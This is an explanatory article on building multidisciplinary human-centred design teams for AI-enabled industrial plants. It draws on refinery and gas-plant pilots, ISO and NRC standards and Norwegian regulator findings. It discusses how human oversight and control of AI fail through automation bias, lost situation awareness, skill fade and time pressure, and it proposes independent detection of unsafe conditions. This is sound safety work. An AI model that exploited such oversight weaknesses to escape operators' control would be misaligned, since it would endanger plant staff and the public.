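# Multidisciplinary human-centred design teams for AI-enabled industrial systems

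## What is a human-centred design team for industrial AI?

Refineries, gas plants, offshore platforms, power stations and ships run on control systems that people supervise, usually from a control room or a bridge. Companies are now adding to these systems machine-learning software that learns patterns from data such as pressures, flows, vibrations and past alarms. An AI-enabled industrial system is an installation in which such software advises the staff or controls part of the process. The term covers the software and the people, procedures and equipment around it.

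A human-centred design team designs an AI-enabled industrial system around the people who will run it. The team typically combines engineers who know the process, data scientists who build the model, operators who run the plant, and specialists in human factors, the study of how to fit systems to people's abilities and limits. Besides designing screens, the team must decide how much warning an operator gets, who may switch the software off, and what everyone does when the software is wrong.

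### What the AI does in a plant

Industrial AI comes in roughly three kinds, and they differ mainly in who acts on the output.

Some systems only give advice. TotalEnergies has tried one, Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, on a delayed coker at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. A delayed coker uses heat to crack heavy residual oil into lighter products. When steam pressure dips, compressors can trip, and the plant may have to shut down and flare gas. Operators can cut the steam supply to less critical equipment, but they have little time to decide what to cut. According to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), the assistant predicted the dips 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and operators had acted on at least two of its alerts, which is not many. Honeywell (2026), which launched the product commercially in March,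 reports an average of 5 to 10 minutes' warning before an alarm in its pilots. These figures come from Honeywell and from a customer speaking at Honeywell's user conference.

Two other models from the same pilot each reached about 75% accuracy. One predicted the level in the coker's drums, and the other predicted when the heater tubes would need cleaning. TotalEnergies dropped the drum model because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions that the model did not cover. The company saw strong potential in the heater model, whose output closely matched the operators' experience. Accuracy alone did not show whether a model was useful, and judging that required people who knew the work. Thomas Klein, the process control specialist who presented the project, advised other sites to involve operators from the beginning.

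Other systems control part of the process directly, under supervision. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* describes one that Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, announced in October 2025. At the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents run the unit that removes acid gases from raw natural gas. They use reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results. To avoid trial and error on a live gas plant, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulation and checked their reliability before connecting them to the plant's control system, where the existing safety functions still apply. The companies introduced the agents in three phases. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* reports initial results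 of 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases), about 5% less power and less manual intervention by operators. A detailed evaluation was still under way. Less manual intervention reduces operators' work, but it raises the question of what they now watch and how they would know when to take over.

Inspection and maintenance systems look for faults and predict failures. Equinor (2026), the Norwegian energy company, monitors more than 700 rotating machines with 24,000 sensors and puts the value of this at USD 120 million since 2020. Most of the AI it applies to operational data is what it calls "traditional" machine learning, while chatbots and AI agents are separate tools for employees. A prediction about a worn bearing usually leaves time to send someone to look at the machine. At Port Arthur, the operator has minutes to decide whether to act. At Fadhili, the software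 acts first, and anyone who disagrees has to notice and step in. A design team therefore can't copy supervision arrangements from one kind of system to another.

### Human factors and human-centred design

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) treats "human factors" and "ergonomics" as the same thing. Its standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210, 2019) defines this field as both a science and a profession. The science studies how people interact with the other elements of a system. The profession applies the results to design, aiming for both human well-being and the performance of the whole system. Both are required, so a control room that produces more gas by exhausting its operators would not meet the definition.

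Human factors became a condition of control-room design in American nuclear plants after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Studies of that accident, Chernobyl and others found that poor control rooms, procedures and training had contributed significantly to the accidents by leading people to make errors, according to the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. These findings shifted attention from the people who made the errors to the control rooms they worked in.

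US rules now require nuclear control rooms to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles" and to have a console that displays the plant's main safety parameters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still refers to these and related rules as the Three Mile Island requirements. Its reviewers examine the whole design process in twelve parts, from the analysis of operators' tasks to the monitoring of their performance after start-up. For the first part, a licence applicant must show that it has a human factors design team with suitable members and enough authority. Formal design teams that a regulator can inspect therefore predate the current wave of industrial AI, as the NRC published the first version of its review model in 1994.

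The main reference for control rooms in general is ISO's *Ergonomic design of control centres* (2000), or ISO 11064-1. It defines human-centred design as an approach to developing interactive systems that concentrates on making them usable and treats operators as "control agents who maintain authority within a working system". The part about authority matters most for AI, because it excludes software that operators cannot overrule, however usable its display. ISO 9241-210, the more general standard, also defines human-centred design by usability and the application of human factors knowledge, but its definition does not mention authority, so a team could follow it and still build such software.

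ISO 11064-1 is old by software standards, but two of its points apply well to machine learning. First, showing that one element of a design works in isolation does not show that the assembled system works. A model's accuracy on historical data is therefore weak evidence of how a crew will perform with it at night during a plant upset. Second, any modification, however minor, can have unwanted side effects, and this includes retraining a model. The standard was still the published edition when its latest ISO review closed in June 2025.

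ISO 9241-210 provides the working method, a cycle of four activities. A team designing a steam-pressure warning for a coker might carry them out as follows.

1. Understand the context of use. The team finds out who sits at the console, what else they are doing when pressure drops and which equipment they cut first. The result is a description of the users and of the work as it is today.
2. Specify the user requirements. Operators may need the warning early enough to cut steam in an orderly way, together with some indication of its cause.
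3. Produce design solutions. The team starts with sketches and moves on to working prototypes.
4. Evaluate the designs against the requirements. Operators use a prototype in realistic scenarios on a simulated plant (a simulator trial), and after start-up the team keeps collecting evidence from daily use.

If operators miss the warning among twenty other alarms, the team goes back to whichever activity went wrong. Perhaps the display was poor, or perhaps nobody had understood how busy the console gets. According to ISO, the cycle is repeated because many needs emerge only once people have a proposed solution in front of them, so nobody can specify every detail of the interaction at the start. ISO confirmed this standard in 2025. Its stated scope does not include detailed coverage of health or safety, so heavy industrial sites such as refineries need their usual safety engineering alongside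 the cycle.

ISO also defines "user" broadly, to include people who operate a system, maintain it, train others on it or use its output. For a system like Equinor's, users would include the maintenance planner and the technician as well as the control-room operator.

### Human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce the risks of using it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar that drew on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It is narrower than common usage, in which "human oversight" sometimes means any arrangement with a person near the software.

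Monitoring and intervention are both essential. To monitor, people need to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is available in the situation. An operator who sees that the software is wrong but cannot override it can only watch, and a stop button helps little if the operator cannot tell when to press it.

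Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three ways of achieving this, from least to most difficult. The first is handover, in which a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At a plant like Fadhili, an operator would resume control of acid gas removal. Even handover requires situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in the process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The second, error detection, is harder because the software may appear to be working normally while its output is wrong. The person has to notice the error and decide whether to override the software. The third, synergy, is hardest, partly because unnecessary interventions also count against it. People must correct the software when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, so that the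 two together do better than either would alone.

No single person can do all of this from a console, so the framework divides oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs as they appear. A control-room operator who rejects a recommendation or switches the software to manual is working in this layer.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases. Engineers might find over several weeks that a model is losing accuracy because the plant has changed since its training, a problem known as model drift. They can then retrain the model, redesign the system or change the way people work with it.
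- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer might use incident reports to order changes to a system.

People in different layers have to communicate. An operator can override the same bad recommendation every night, but only someone in the systemic layer can remove its cause. Gaube and colleagues tested their template for documenting oversight on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. None of these is a process plant, though air traffic control, like plant operation, involves continuous monitoring and time pressure.

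### Meaningful human control

Some safety researchers think oversight is the wrong goal, or at least too limited a one. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, prefer "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it meant that people, not algorithms, should control critical decisions. Researchers later applied the term to self-driving cars, and Johnsen and Park apply it to oil and gas, shipping and other industries.

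One definition of meaningful human control is the ability of humans to control a system, including its people, technology and organisation, to avoid accidents, within the limits of human ability. Accidents include harm to health, safety, security and the environment. The source of this definition contrasts it with human oversight in the European Union's AI Act, which it describes as focused on designing high-risk AI so that people can monitor it and intervene.

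They prefer "control" mainly because it covers everything that makes successful intervention possible. They describe it as a continuous cycle of design, operation and learning. During design, a team analyses safety-critical tasks, plans the alarms and tests the result with users. During operation, the company has to keep workload, training and staffing at levels that let people stay in control. After an incident, investigators should ask why the operators' actions made sense to them at the time, and look for design flaws before settling on "human error".

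Meaningful human control, the broader term, also depends on whether the operator has enough time to respond. Johnsen and Park cite an alarm guideline under which an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes. Suppose a company appoints and trains an overseer and installs an override button, but the process leaves 90 seconds to respond. The company could claim to have human oversight, but it would not have meaningful human control by Johnsen and Park's definition, because the design requires something that people can't reliably do. Compared with the guideline's ten minutes per alarm, Honeywell's 5 to 10 minutes of extra warning is a substantial gain, provided that operators don't spend it deciding whether to trust the warning.

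The case for preferring the term "meaningful human control" to "oversight" is strong against a narrow reading of the AI Act but weaker against Gaube and colleagues. Their systemic layer already includes redesigning the technology and changing the organisation, and they would also reject oversight that fails to reduce harm. The terms still differ in meaning, because oversight is something people do, while meaningful human control is a property of the whole installation that a team can build in or leave out before anyone starts work there. Control is therefore the more natural goal for a design team, although "oversight" is more useful for assigning duties to named people.

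The vocabulary has not settled. In *Book Review*, an article about a collection on maritime autonomy that Johnsen co-edited, Aarset (2026) describes meaningful human control as people keeping situation awareness, the authority to decide and the ability to intervene. These conditions are close to Gaube and colleagues' preconditions for oversight.

### The people who design and the people who oversee

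The design team does much of its work before start-up, when it decides what the software may do, what the operators will see and how they can intervene. The overseers then work within those decisions. For example, if the team doesn't include an indication of the model's uncertainty, the operator on shift can't check it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can leave people responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so.

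In practice the two groups share members. Gaube and colleagues define roles by function, so one person can hold several. An operator who follows the software's advice and also watches for its mistakes is both a user and an overseer, and may earlier have served on the project as a user representative, speaking for the colleagues who would work with the system. Designers can also be overseers. Gaube and colleagues' example of systemic oversight is a system designer who watches for model drift and eventually retrains the system. ISO likewise expects a control-room design team to be available at the appropriate times throughout the project's life cycle, and its design process ends with a review after commissioning.

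Having some of the same people design and oversee the system has advantages. An operator who helped design a display knows what it leaves out, and an engineer who built a model can often tell why its accuracy is falling. But that engineer is also judging their own work, and may be slow to conclude that the plant should switch the model off. This is a good reason to give some of the oversight to people who had no part in the design.

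## Why does human oversight fail when one discipline designs it?

Oversight depends on knowledge that no single profession has, so bringing in independent overseers is not enough. Data scientists know how the model performs on data, human factors specialists know how long people can concentrate and what they tend to overlook, and operators know how the plant behaves when something is wrong. If one of these groups designs the oversight alone, the arrangement can pass all of that group's tests and still fail in operation, for example on a night shift.

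The classic explanation is *Ironies of automation*, a 1983 paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), co-written by Sidney Dekker, explains that an irony in Bainbridge's sense is a solution that makes a problem worse. Designers automate what they can, partly because they consider people unreliable, and leave the rest to the operator. *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a review by the risk-management company DNV for Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, says the remainder can be an arbitrary set of tasks with little support. These tasks usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

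The human factors researcher Mica Endsley extended the argument in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). A system that keeps learning, or that its supplier often updates, is harder to predict than a conventional controller. People also tend to overestimate the ability of a system that seems reliable.

### How operators lose track of an automated process

Suppose software controls acid gas removal, as at Fadhili, and the sensor measuring acid gas in the treated gas starts to read too low. The gas appears cleaner than it is, so the software cuts back on steam and amine. No alarm sounds, and it is the operator's job to notice the error.

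To oversee a system, an operator first has to pay attention. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Good automation produces that kind of display. A human factors specialist would expect this problem from the first sketch of the job. A control engineer could easily miss it, because a fall in manual interventions normally counts as success, whether operators have nothing to correct or have stopped looking.

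Even an attentive operator may not know what is going on. People who adjust a process by hand learn about its condition from how it responds. Once software makes the adjustments, they can end up "out of the loop", with poor situation awareness. If the automation then fails, as Markussen and colleagues describe, they have to work out what is happening and regain control at the same time, under a very heavy workload. In the example, the operator would have to discover that the gas is off specification, that the amine flow is too low and that the sensor is wrong. A software developer might think that showing all the values on the screen solves this problem. A human factors specialist would know that it doesn't, but would need an operator to say which values give the first sign of trouble.

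Oversight can also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In Havtil's *AI on human terms*, Jan Tore Ludvigsen, head of organisational safety and human factors at Equinor, describes how drivers in eastern Norway sometimes follow their GPS onto ski trails that serve as roads in summer. Some see that they are on a ski trail but keep going until the car gets stuck. The same habit may be harder to spot in a control room. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that people can keep reviewing and approving an AI agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details. A log full of approvals is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the actions.

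Human factors specialists know automation bias well, but they can't correct it alone. If they just tell operators to trust the model less, operators may ignore it when it is right. Operators need to know when the model tends to be wrong, and only the people who built and tested it can tell them.

An operator who decides to take over may no longer have the skill to do so. Skills fade without practice, and operators lose that practice when software runs the unit well. Bainbridge pointed out that operators take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than before. Experienced operators and trainers would expect this problem. A project team may miss it whatever its members' professions, because the loss of skill can come years after the project ends. A simulator trial before start-up won't reveal it either if the crew still has the skills it gained from running the plant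 by hand.

Finally, the operator may do everything right and still run out of time. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe this problem in power grids in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (2025). An overloaded line heats up, expands and eventually disconnects automatically. The "last time to decide" is that deadline minus the time a remedy takes to work. If a line will disconnect in 12 minutes and the remedy takes 9, the control room has 3 minutes to judge the AI's recommendation.

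A data scientist might add an explanation to every recommendation to help the operator. Markussen and colleagues distinguish explainability, which helps people learn how a system works and when it won't, from transparency, which shows what it is doing now and is about to do. With 3 minutes left to act, a long explanation may only use up time, and a few essential current figures will probably help more. The data scientist knows what information the model can provide, the human factors specialist knows how much a person can take in, and the operator or process engineer knows how long the remedy takes. They have to combine what they know to find out whether oversight is possible.

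These problems can also arise when a person, rather than the software, makes the final decision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists over-reliance, reduced situation awareness and loss of skill as possible effects of AI in such cases. The problems get worse as the software improves, because an operator who rarely needs to step in has less reason to watch and gets less practice at intervening.

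Markussen and colleagues consider the research behind these warnings equally relevant to AI, although much of it concerns older automation and some of the newer studies they cite involve car drivers and ferry operators. That is reasonable because most of the difficulties come from the operator's position, whatever software is used. The research gives a team good reason to look for these weaknesses in its own design, but it doesn't show how often that team's operators would miss a fault.

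### What human factors specialists and operators miss

Most of these failures are about people, but human factors specialists would make different mistakes if they handled the whole design alone. In the acid gas example, they might give the operator a clear trend of gas quality and a well-chosen alarm. If both take their value from the faulty sensor, the gas will still appear to meet its specification, however good the display is. Markussen and colleagues warn that bad data can mislead the software and the operator together. Someone who knows where the data come from has to point out this risk.

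Machine-learning models also fail in ways that experience with pumps and valves does not prepare people for:

- Plants have plenty of data from normal operation and little from faults and accidents. A model may therefore be weakest during an upset, which is when operators most want help.
- Conditions outside a model's training do not necessarily trigger an alarm. The model may go on producing output that looks normal.
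- A model's output can influence the data that engineers later use to retrain it, so that an early bias grows.
- Some AI systems give different results when engineers repeat a test with the same input. One successful simulator trial then proves less than it would for conventional software.

Oversight can also fail when people give the model a narrow task. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how such a model may leave out a hazard that it would otherwise report. For example, an inspection system told to look for corrosion might report none, and an operator could conclude that the equipment is in good condition, although the model had not assessed anything else. The data scientist knows that the model checked only for corrosion, but may not know that the operator interprets the result more broadly.

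Dekker and his co-author argue that the human factors profession tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability to remove or control, although few of its usual solutions would work without that variation. A specialist with this outlook might write a strict procedure for responding to AI advice, which would make operators more consistent but could remove the room for judgement they need when the advice is wrong.

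Operators know the process but not necessarily the model, and on shift, knowing the process may matter more. Markussen and colleagues expect a deep understanding of the process to be more useful, in most cases, than an understanding of the algorithm when people have to recognise an unsafe condition from raw measurements. Knowledge of models and data matters most earlier, when the team decides which measurements the operator will have and whether they are independent of the AI.

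### What Norway's offshore regulator has seen

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Havtil, describe what happens when this mix of knowledge is missing. They draw on audits since 2018, meetings with AI suppliers and the companies that use their products, and studies Havtil commissioned.

Many of the experts and managers the researchers met said their systems would be safe because there would always be "humans in the loop" to detect problems and intervene. Some developers and leaders seemed not to know the research on how poorly people do this. Some developers had come from other industries and knew little about major offshore accidents. Some also didn't know that Norwegian rules require companies to qualify new technology before deploying it, by setting criteria and showing through tests that it meets them.

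The people who could have filled these gaps were often absent. Human factors experts had a limited part in the projects. Safety delegates, the elected workers' representatives on health and safety, frequently had none, even when a project brought significant technical and organisational change. User representatives were involved to some extent, but some joined late, and some focused on normal operations rather than on how the system would perform in a failure or accident. Including an operator on the team therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will consider failures and accidents.

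Developers also tended to assess the risk of one person using one system. A control room or a driller's cabin usually has several people working with many systems, and the combined load can be too much even when each part looks manageable. Suppose that four AI tools each ask an operator for two urgent decisions an hour. Each supplier could correctly assess its own two as manageable, but the operator would face eight, which is more than the six high-priority alarms an hour in the guideline that Johnsen and Park cite.

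Lootz and colleagues stress that their findings were mixed, as they also met AI developers who knew a lot about major accident risk. Some strongly opposed the use in high-risk work of chatbot-style systems that search company documents, because these systems can invent or subtly change safety-critical information.

This is a regulator's account, without counts of projects or a comparison group, so it can't show how common the weaknesses are or whether they lead to accidents. Nobody had reported an AI-related incident to Havtil, but the industry had no criteria for reporting one, so the absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. The account is still valuable because it covers several years and many companies, and draws on projects that outsiders cannot see. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* (2025), Lootz says an interdisciplinary approach with broad involvement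 of users and workers is essential, though this is an experienced inspector's judgement rather than a trial result.

### How people design jobs for others

Ignorance of the research may not be the only reason projects leave operators with dull monitoring jobs. People seem to design poor jobs for others quite readily, as Parker, Andrei and Van den Broeck found in three studies (*Poor Work Design Begets Poor Work Design*, 2019).

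In the first study, 211 students divided 32 office tasks among four employees. About 68% grouped similar tasks together, for instance by giving one person all the photocopying. Only 2.4% said they had tried to make the jobs interesting or motivating.

The second study involved 218 professionals, of whom 179 worked in health and safety and 39 were organisational psychologists. They turned a half-time clerical job, made up of photocopying and similar routine tasks, into a full-time one by choosing four more tasks from a list of eleven. Five of the eleven were just as repetitive. The other six, such as helping to computerise court documents, offered more variety or independence. The researchers explained that the worker was able to do every task and that someone else would do any the participants didn't choose.

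A substantial minority made the boring job more boring, though the exact share is uncertain. The paper reports that 30% added no varied tasks and 42% added four, which would give an average of at most 2.5 varied tasks, but it also reports an average of 3.1. In a Harvard Business Review article, the same researchers reported that 45% made the job more boring.

Participants also considered a warehouse worker who often ran to collect goods and still missed her time targets. More than two-thirds would have sent her on training, and nearly a quarter would have threatened to cut her pay. The equivalent in a control room is to retrain an operator who missed a warning but not change the warning itself.

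Expertise made some difference. The psychologists gave the clerk more varied work than the safety professionals did. Participants with more freedom in their own jobs also gave the clerk more varied work. Knowing job design theory was not enough by itself, although people who knew it were less inclined to try to fix the worker. The third study, of 602 people in many occupations, again found that those with more freedom at work were more likely to choose better-designed work as a solution.

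None of these samples consisted of engineers, and the tasks were hypothetical office and service work, so applying the findings to control rooms is an inference. In *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, Parker and Grote (2020) are "quite confident" that engineers get little education in work design, but they offer no data. Still, if safety professionals give a clerk more photocopying when they could easily do otherwise, engineers under deadline pressure seem unlikely to do reliably better.

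Parker and Grote also describe a 1990 study that bears more directly on oversight. It compared automated manufacturing equipment staffed by operators who could deal with problems themselves with equipment staffed by operators who only monitored it and left problems to specialists. The equipment performed better and the operators had higher well-being when they could solve problems, especially where the process was highly variable. A team can apply this by giving operators regular work besides monitoring that keeps them involved with the process.

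### When no one could do the job

A more radical objection is that people cannot do some oversight tasks, however good the design. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), by the policy scholar Ben Green, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what they ask. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because a person appears to be guarding against errors. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it.

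Green was writing about government decisions. Industrial plants have some advantages because physical processes obey known laws, operators can practise on simulators, and separate equipment can shut the plant down. But Green's objection holds for at least some industrial tasks. Markussen and colleagues say that small deviations from normal may be difficult to spot however much the operator knows, which is a serious problem in a plant that runs close to its safety limits. Neither training nor a better screen will remove this difficulty.

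A design team therefore has to decide, for each task, whether a person could do what the design requires, rather than assume that human oversight will work. If a person couldn't, the team can try to give people more time, restrict the conditions in which the AI runs, or leave the AI out. Equinor left out an AI control-room assistant that proved unreliable in simulator trials.

Ludvigsen supports the European Union's requirement for human control of AI, but objects when technology companies say their products are suitable for safety-critical work provided that people monitor them. Responsibility then passes to the end user. The supplier knows the model makes errors, and names a human check as the condition for using it safely. When an error gets through, the operator appears to have failed to meet that condition, even if nobody could have met it.

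Lootz and colleagues mention models whose accuracy in testing was 70%, 80% or 90%. Even at 90%, one output in ten is wrong, and someone has to identify it. They also found that suppliers did not always tell buyers about product changes or updates, so an operator could be responsible for a model that no longer behaves as it did in training.

Ludvigsen speaks for a buyer of such systems, and a supplier could fairly reply that it doesn't control staffing or training at the plant. Both positions are reasonable, so the team should settle the matter before anyone signs a contract. A promise of "human monitoring" is too vague to test. The supplier and the operating company can write down what the operator has to notice, from which information and how quickly, and then show that operators can do it. If operators can't, they should not be given the duty.

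### Detecting unsafe conditions automatically

If people can't reliably notice that the AI has put the plant in danger, equipment may be able to detect it. Markussen and colleagues recommend that the industry explore automatic detection of unsafe conditions caused by AI. The idea builds on an old principle in process safety. A shutdown system with its own pressure sensor acts when the pressure passes a set limit, whether a stuck valve, an operator or an AI model caused the rise. It works without anyone having to pay attention or understand the model.

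The detection has to be independent of the AI system. In the acid gas example, a second sensor with its own alarm could detect the fault, whereas an alarm that used the first sensor would not sound. Another option is to compare the AI's output with that of a conventional program, provided the two don't share bad data.

Automatic detection works best when a few measurements are enough to define danger. It is harder when an unsafe condition depends on a combination of circumstances that someone has to interpret, and Markussen and colleagues expect that a person will still have to decide in such cases. They also note that more automation can often make independent detection difficult, so that safety depends on some complex functions always working correctly. They present their proposal as a direction for development, not a finished method.

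Process engineers have to say which conditions are dangerous and which measurements would reveal them. Data and control engineers have to check that those measurements are independent of the AI. Operators and human factors specialists need to help decide where to set the limits for these measurements and whether the equipment should give a warning or shut the process down, because limits that are too strict will cause false alarms that add to operators' workload and teach them to ignore the system. For some uses of AI there may be no independent way to detect danger, and Markussen and colleagues expect this to limit where companies can safely introduce AI.

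## Who should be on the team?

A project can start from two published models of team membership, one in the control-room standard ISO 11064-1 and the other in the US nuclear regulator's review model.

### Two models from before AI

ISO 11064-1 sets out nine design principles, two of which concern team membership. Principle 7 is user participation, a structured way of involving future users throughout the design. ISO includes it because experienced users have practical knowledge that designers often lack and that may not be written down, and because people who take part in a design develop a sense of owning it. Principle 8 is to have an interdisciplinary team oversee and influence every phase of the project. The team may include system and process engineers, ergonomists, architects and industrial designers, and the mix can change with the project's size and phase.

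In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Under principle 8, a project *should* form a team, which *may* include ergonomists. The team *shall* include users or their representatives when the project changes an existing system, and a new system requires both experienced and future users. Principle 8 strictly requires no other members, so a team with no human factors specialist could satisfy it.

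The NRC is more specific. It lists thirteen areas of expertise, with typical contributions from each:

1. Technical project management keeps the schedule for the human factors work and provides a central contact.
2. Systems engineering explains what the main plant systems are for, how they behave and what their specifications are.
3. Nuclear engineering explains how the plant controls the reaction and generates power.
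4. Instrumentation and control engineering contributes knowledge of control and display hardware and of what the displays contain.
5. Architect engineering covers the structure and layout of the plant, including the control room and local control stations.
6. Human factors engineering brings knowledge of people's abilities and limits, carries out the human factors analyses and helps resolve the problems they uncover.
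7. Plant operations describes what operating tasks involve and the conditions in which people do them.
8. Computer system engineering covers the data processing behind displays and controls.
9. Plant procedure development contributes to emergency procedures, computer-based procedures and training.
10. Personnel training develops the training programmes and picks up training needs that arise elsewhere in the design.
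11. Systems safety engineering identifies hazards and passes the results to those who analyse risk and human error.
12. Maintainability and inspectability engineering explains maintenance and inspection tasks, and helps make sure that people can maintain the control room itself.
13. Reliability and availability engineering assesses how dependable components and systems are, and contributes to the analysis of human error.

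On a team for a refinery or a ship, experts in that process would replace the nuclear engineers. The list's breadth is still useful in other industries, because ten of the thirteen areas help to write the scenarios the team uses to analyse tasks or test the design. Specialists in each discipline know different ways a plant can go wrong, so a team without one of them may miss a test.

Most of the NRC's areas of expertise require a bachelor's degree and about four years of relevant experience. The plant operations expert is the only member who doesn't need a degree, but must hold or have held a senior reactor operator's licence and have two years of relevant operating experience. A retired operator could therefore qualify, but would see the design differently from the future users ISO includes, who will have to work in the new control room. A project can take its range of expertise from the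 NRC, but it should follow ISO in including the people who will use the result.

### What AI adds

Neither team model includes anyone who trains machine-learning systems. The nuclear list comes closest with its control and computer engineers, who must know about software quality assurance. But a machine-learning system can run exactly as programmed and still be wrong because of the data it learned from.

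The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written mainly with the Air Force in mind, recommends four areas of expertise for research teams: computer science, human factors engineering, systems engineering and sociotechnical science, which studies how technology and the organisation of work affect each other. The last is missing from the nuclear list. An example of sociotechnical work is in *Human-Centric AI for the Manufacturing Industry*, where Rovelo Ruiz, Geurts and colleagues at Hasselt University in Belgium plan to have sociologists study how operators think AI is changing their jobs, while organisational researchers look at personnel policies and team dynamics. An industrial project will rarely employ a sociologist, so its human factors specialist may have to ask these questions.

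On an industrial project, the data scientist selects the training data, tests the model and identifies its weaknesses. The machine-learning engineer turns the model into software that runs reliably with the plant's other systems. Both need to see the workplace as well as its data. The National Academies describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand because of working conditions that the developers discovered only in the field.

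The data owner is responsible for where the plant's data come from and who may use or change them. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other US agencies and partners in six other countries. The guidance recommends defining the duties of data owners, model developers and end users, partly to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. According to the guidance, good training data depend on operators' expertise, especially for rare safety-related situations. For example, an hour of strange pressure readings could come from a process upset or from a technician calibrating a sensor, and an operator may be the only person who remembers which.

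The team includes cybersecurity staff because attackers can manipulate data or models to produce wrong results or bypass safety measures. These staff need to join early because their advice can change the design. For example, a data scientist may want a permanent connection from a cloud service to the control system, but CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network.

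The supplier knows things about the product that the operating company can't find out alone. CISA advises operating companies to sign contracts that require the supplier to give details of the AI features. They should also ask where the models run, and the supplier should tell them if it finds that the AI can give improper advice. The operating company should control when features can be switched off. Because the supplier also has a product to sell, the operating company needs someone of its own who can question the supplier's answers.

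The team should include someone who will look after the model once it is running. The National Academies recommend that the Air Force create an AI maintenance workforce to curate data, keep checking the model's accuracy and decide when it needs retraining. A plant may need only one such person, but they should join before start-up, while they can still request the measurements and records the job will require.

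Being on the team doesn't guarantee influence. In *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford University describes data scientists who worked closely with users. They had less power than others on their interdisciplinary team and had to compromise on data practices they considered important.

### How the human factors specialist's job changes

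Human factors specialists appear in both older models, but AI changes their work. Vatn and Myklebust (2026) argue in *Human factors in the age of AI* that this work no longer has a clear end. With rule-based software, a specialist could test a design with users, revise it and eventually declare it ready. A model retrained on new data may, a year later, behave differently from the version the operators tested. Specialists, AI experts and operators therefore have to keep working together for as long as the system is in use, and the company has to budget for that.

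The specialist also needs to know more about how people learn. Vatn and Myklebust, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, cite medical research, including a study of colonoscopy, on the risk that doctors lose skill when they rely on AI. In a plant, a specialist might ask which tasks a new operator must do by hand to learn how the process responds. The specialist also has to find out what operators need to know, because an explanation of a model's reasoning can be technically correct and still make no sense to them.

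Finally, existing standards cover little about human factors in AI systems. A specialist can check the lighting of a control room against a standard, but will more often have to justify decisions about AI with research and user tests. Vatn and Myklebust's argument is theoretical, and they did not survey what specialists now do. It still matters for recruitment, because someone who has mainly designed consoles and room layouts may not be the right person for an AI project, even with many years of experience.

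When the human factors specialist joins also matters. In *Applying Human Factors Engineering to Control Room Upgrade Projects*, Edmonds (2015) reports how well six projects complied with their human factors requirements. An onshore plant that involved specialists from the start reached 96% compliance, while an offshore upgrade that involved them at the end of design reached 25%. Edmonds, a human factors consultant, warns that the comparison is not scientifically valid, and a new building is easier to get right than an old one.

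Comparing similar projects is fairer. Of two emergency-service control rooms, the one that involved specialists early scored 78% and the one that involved them after design scored 50%. For two offshore upgrades, the figures were 48% and 25%, with several items unresolved in both. However, the two teams that brought specialists in late had also resisted human factors work, which alone could have lowered their scores. In addition, the scores measure agreement with design requirements, not how well operators performed.

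### The roles and their questions

The table shows an example of a team that combines the roles in the older models with those that AI adds. One person may fill several roles.

| Role | Knowledge | Questions to answer | Likely problem without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project leader | Schedule, budget and responsibilities | When does each expert need to join? Who must agree before work continues? | Experts arrive after the decisions they could have improved |
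| Operator, as user representative | How the plant behaves and how crews actually work | What will I be doing when this alert appears? How would I notice that it was wrong? | The tool fits the written procedure but not a busy shift |
| Maintenance technician | Faults, calibration and temporary bypasses | Which readings change during maintenance? | The model mistakes maintenance work for a process fault |
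| Process engineer | The physics, chemistry and limits of the process | Which conditions are dangerous? How long does a remedy take? | Advice is unsafe or comes too late to use |
| Control and instrumentation engineer | Sensors, controllers and shutdown systems | What happens if the model stops? Which measurements are independent of it? | One faulty sensor misleads the model, the display and the alarm |
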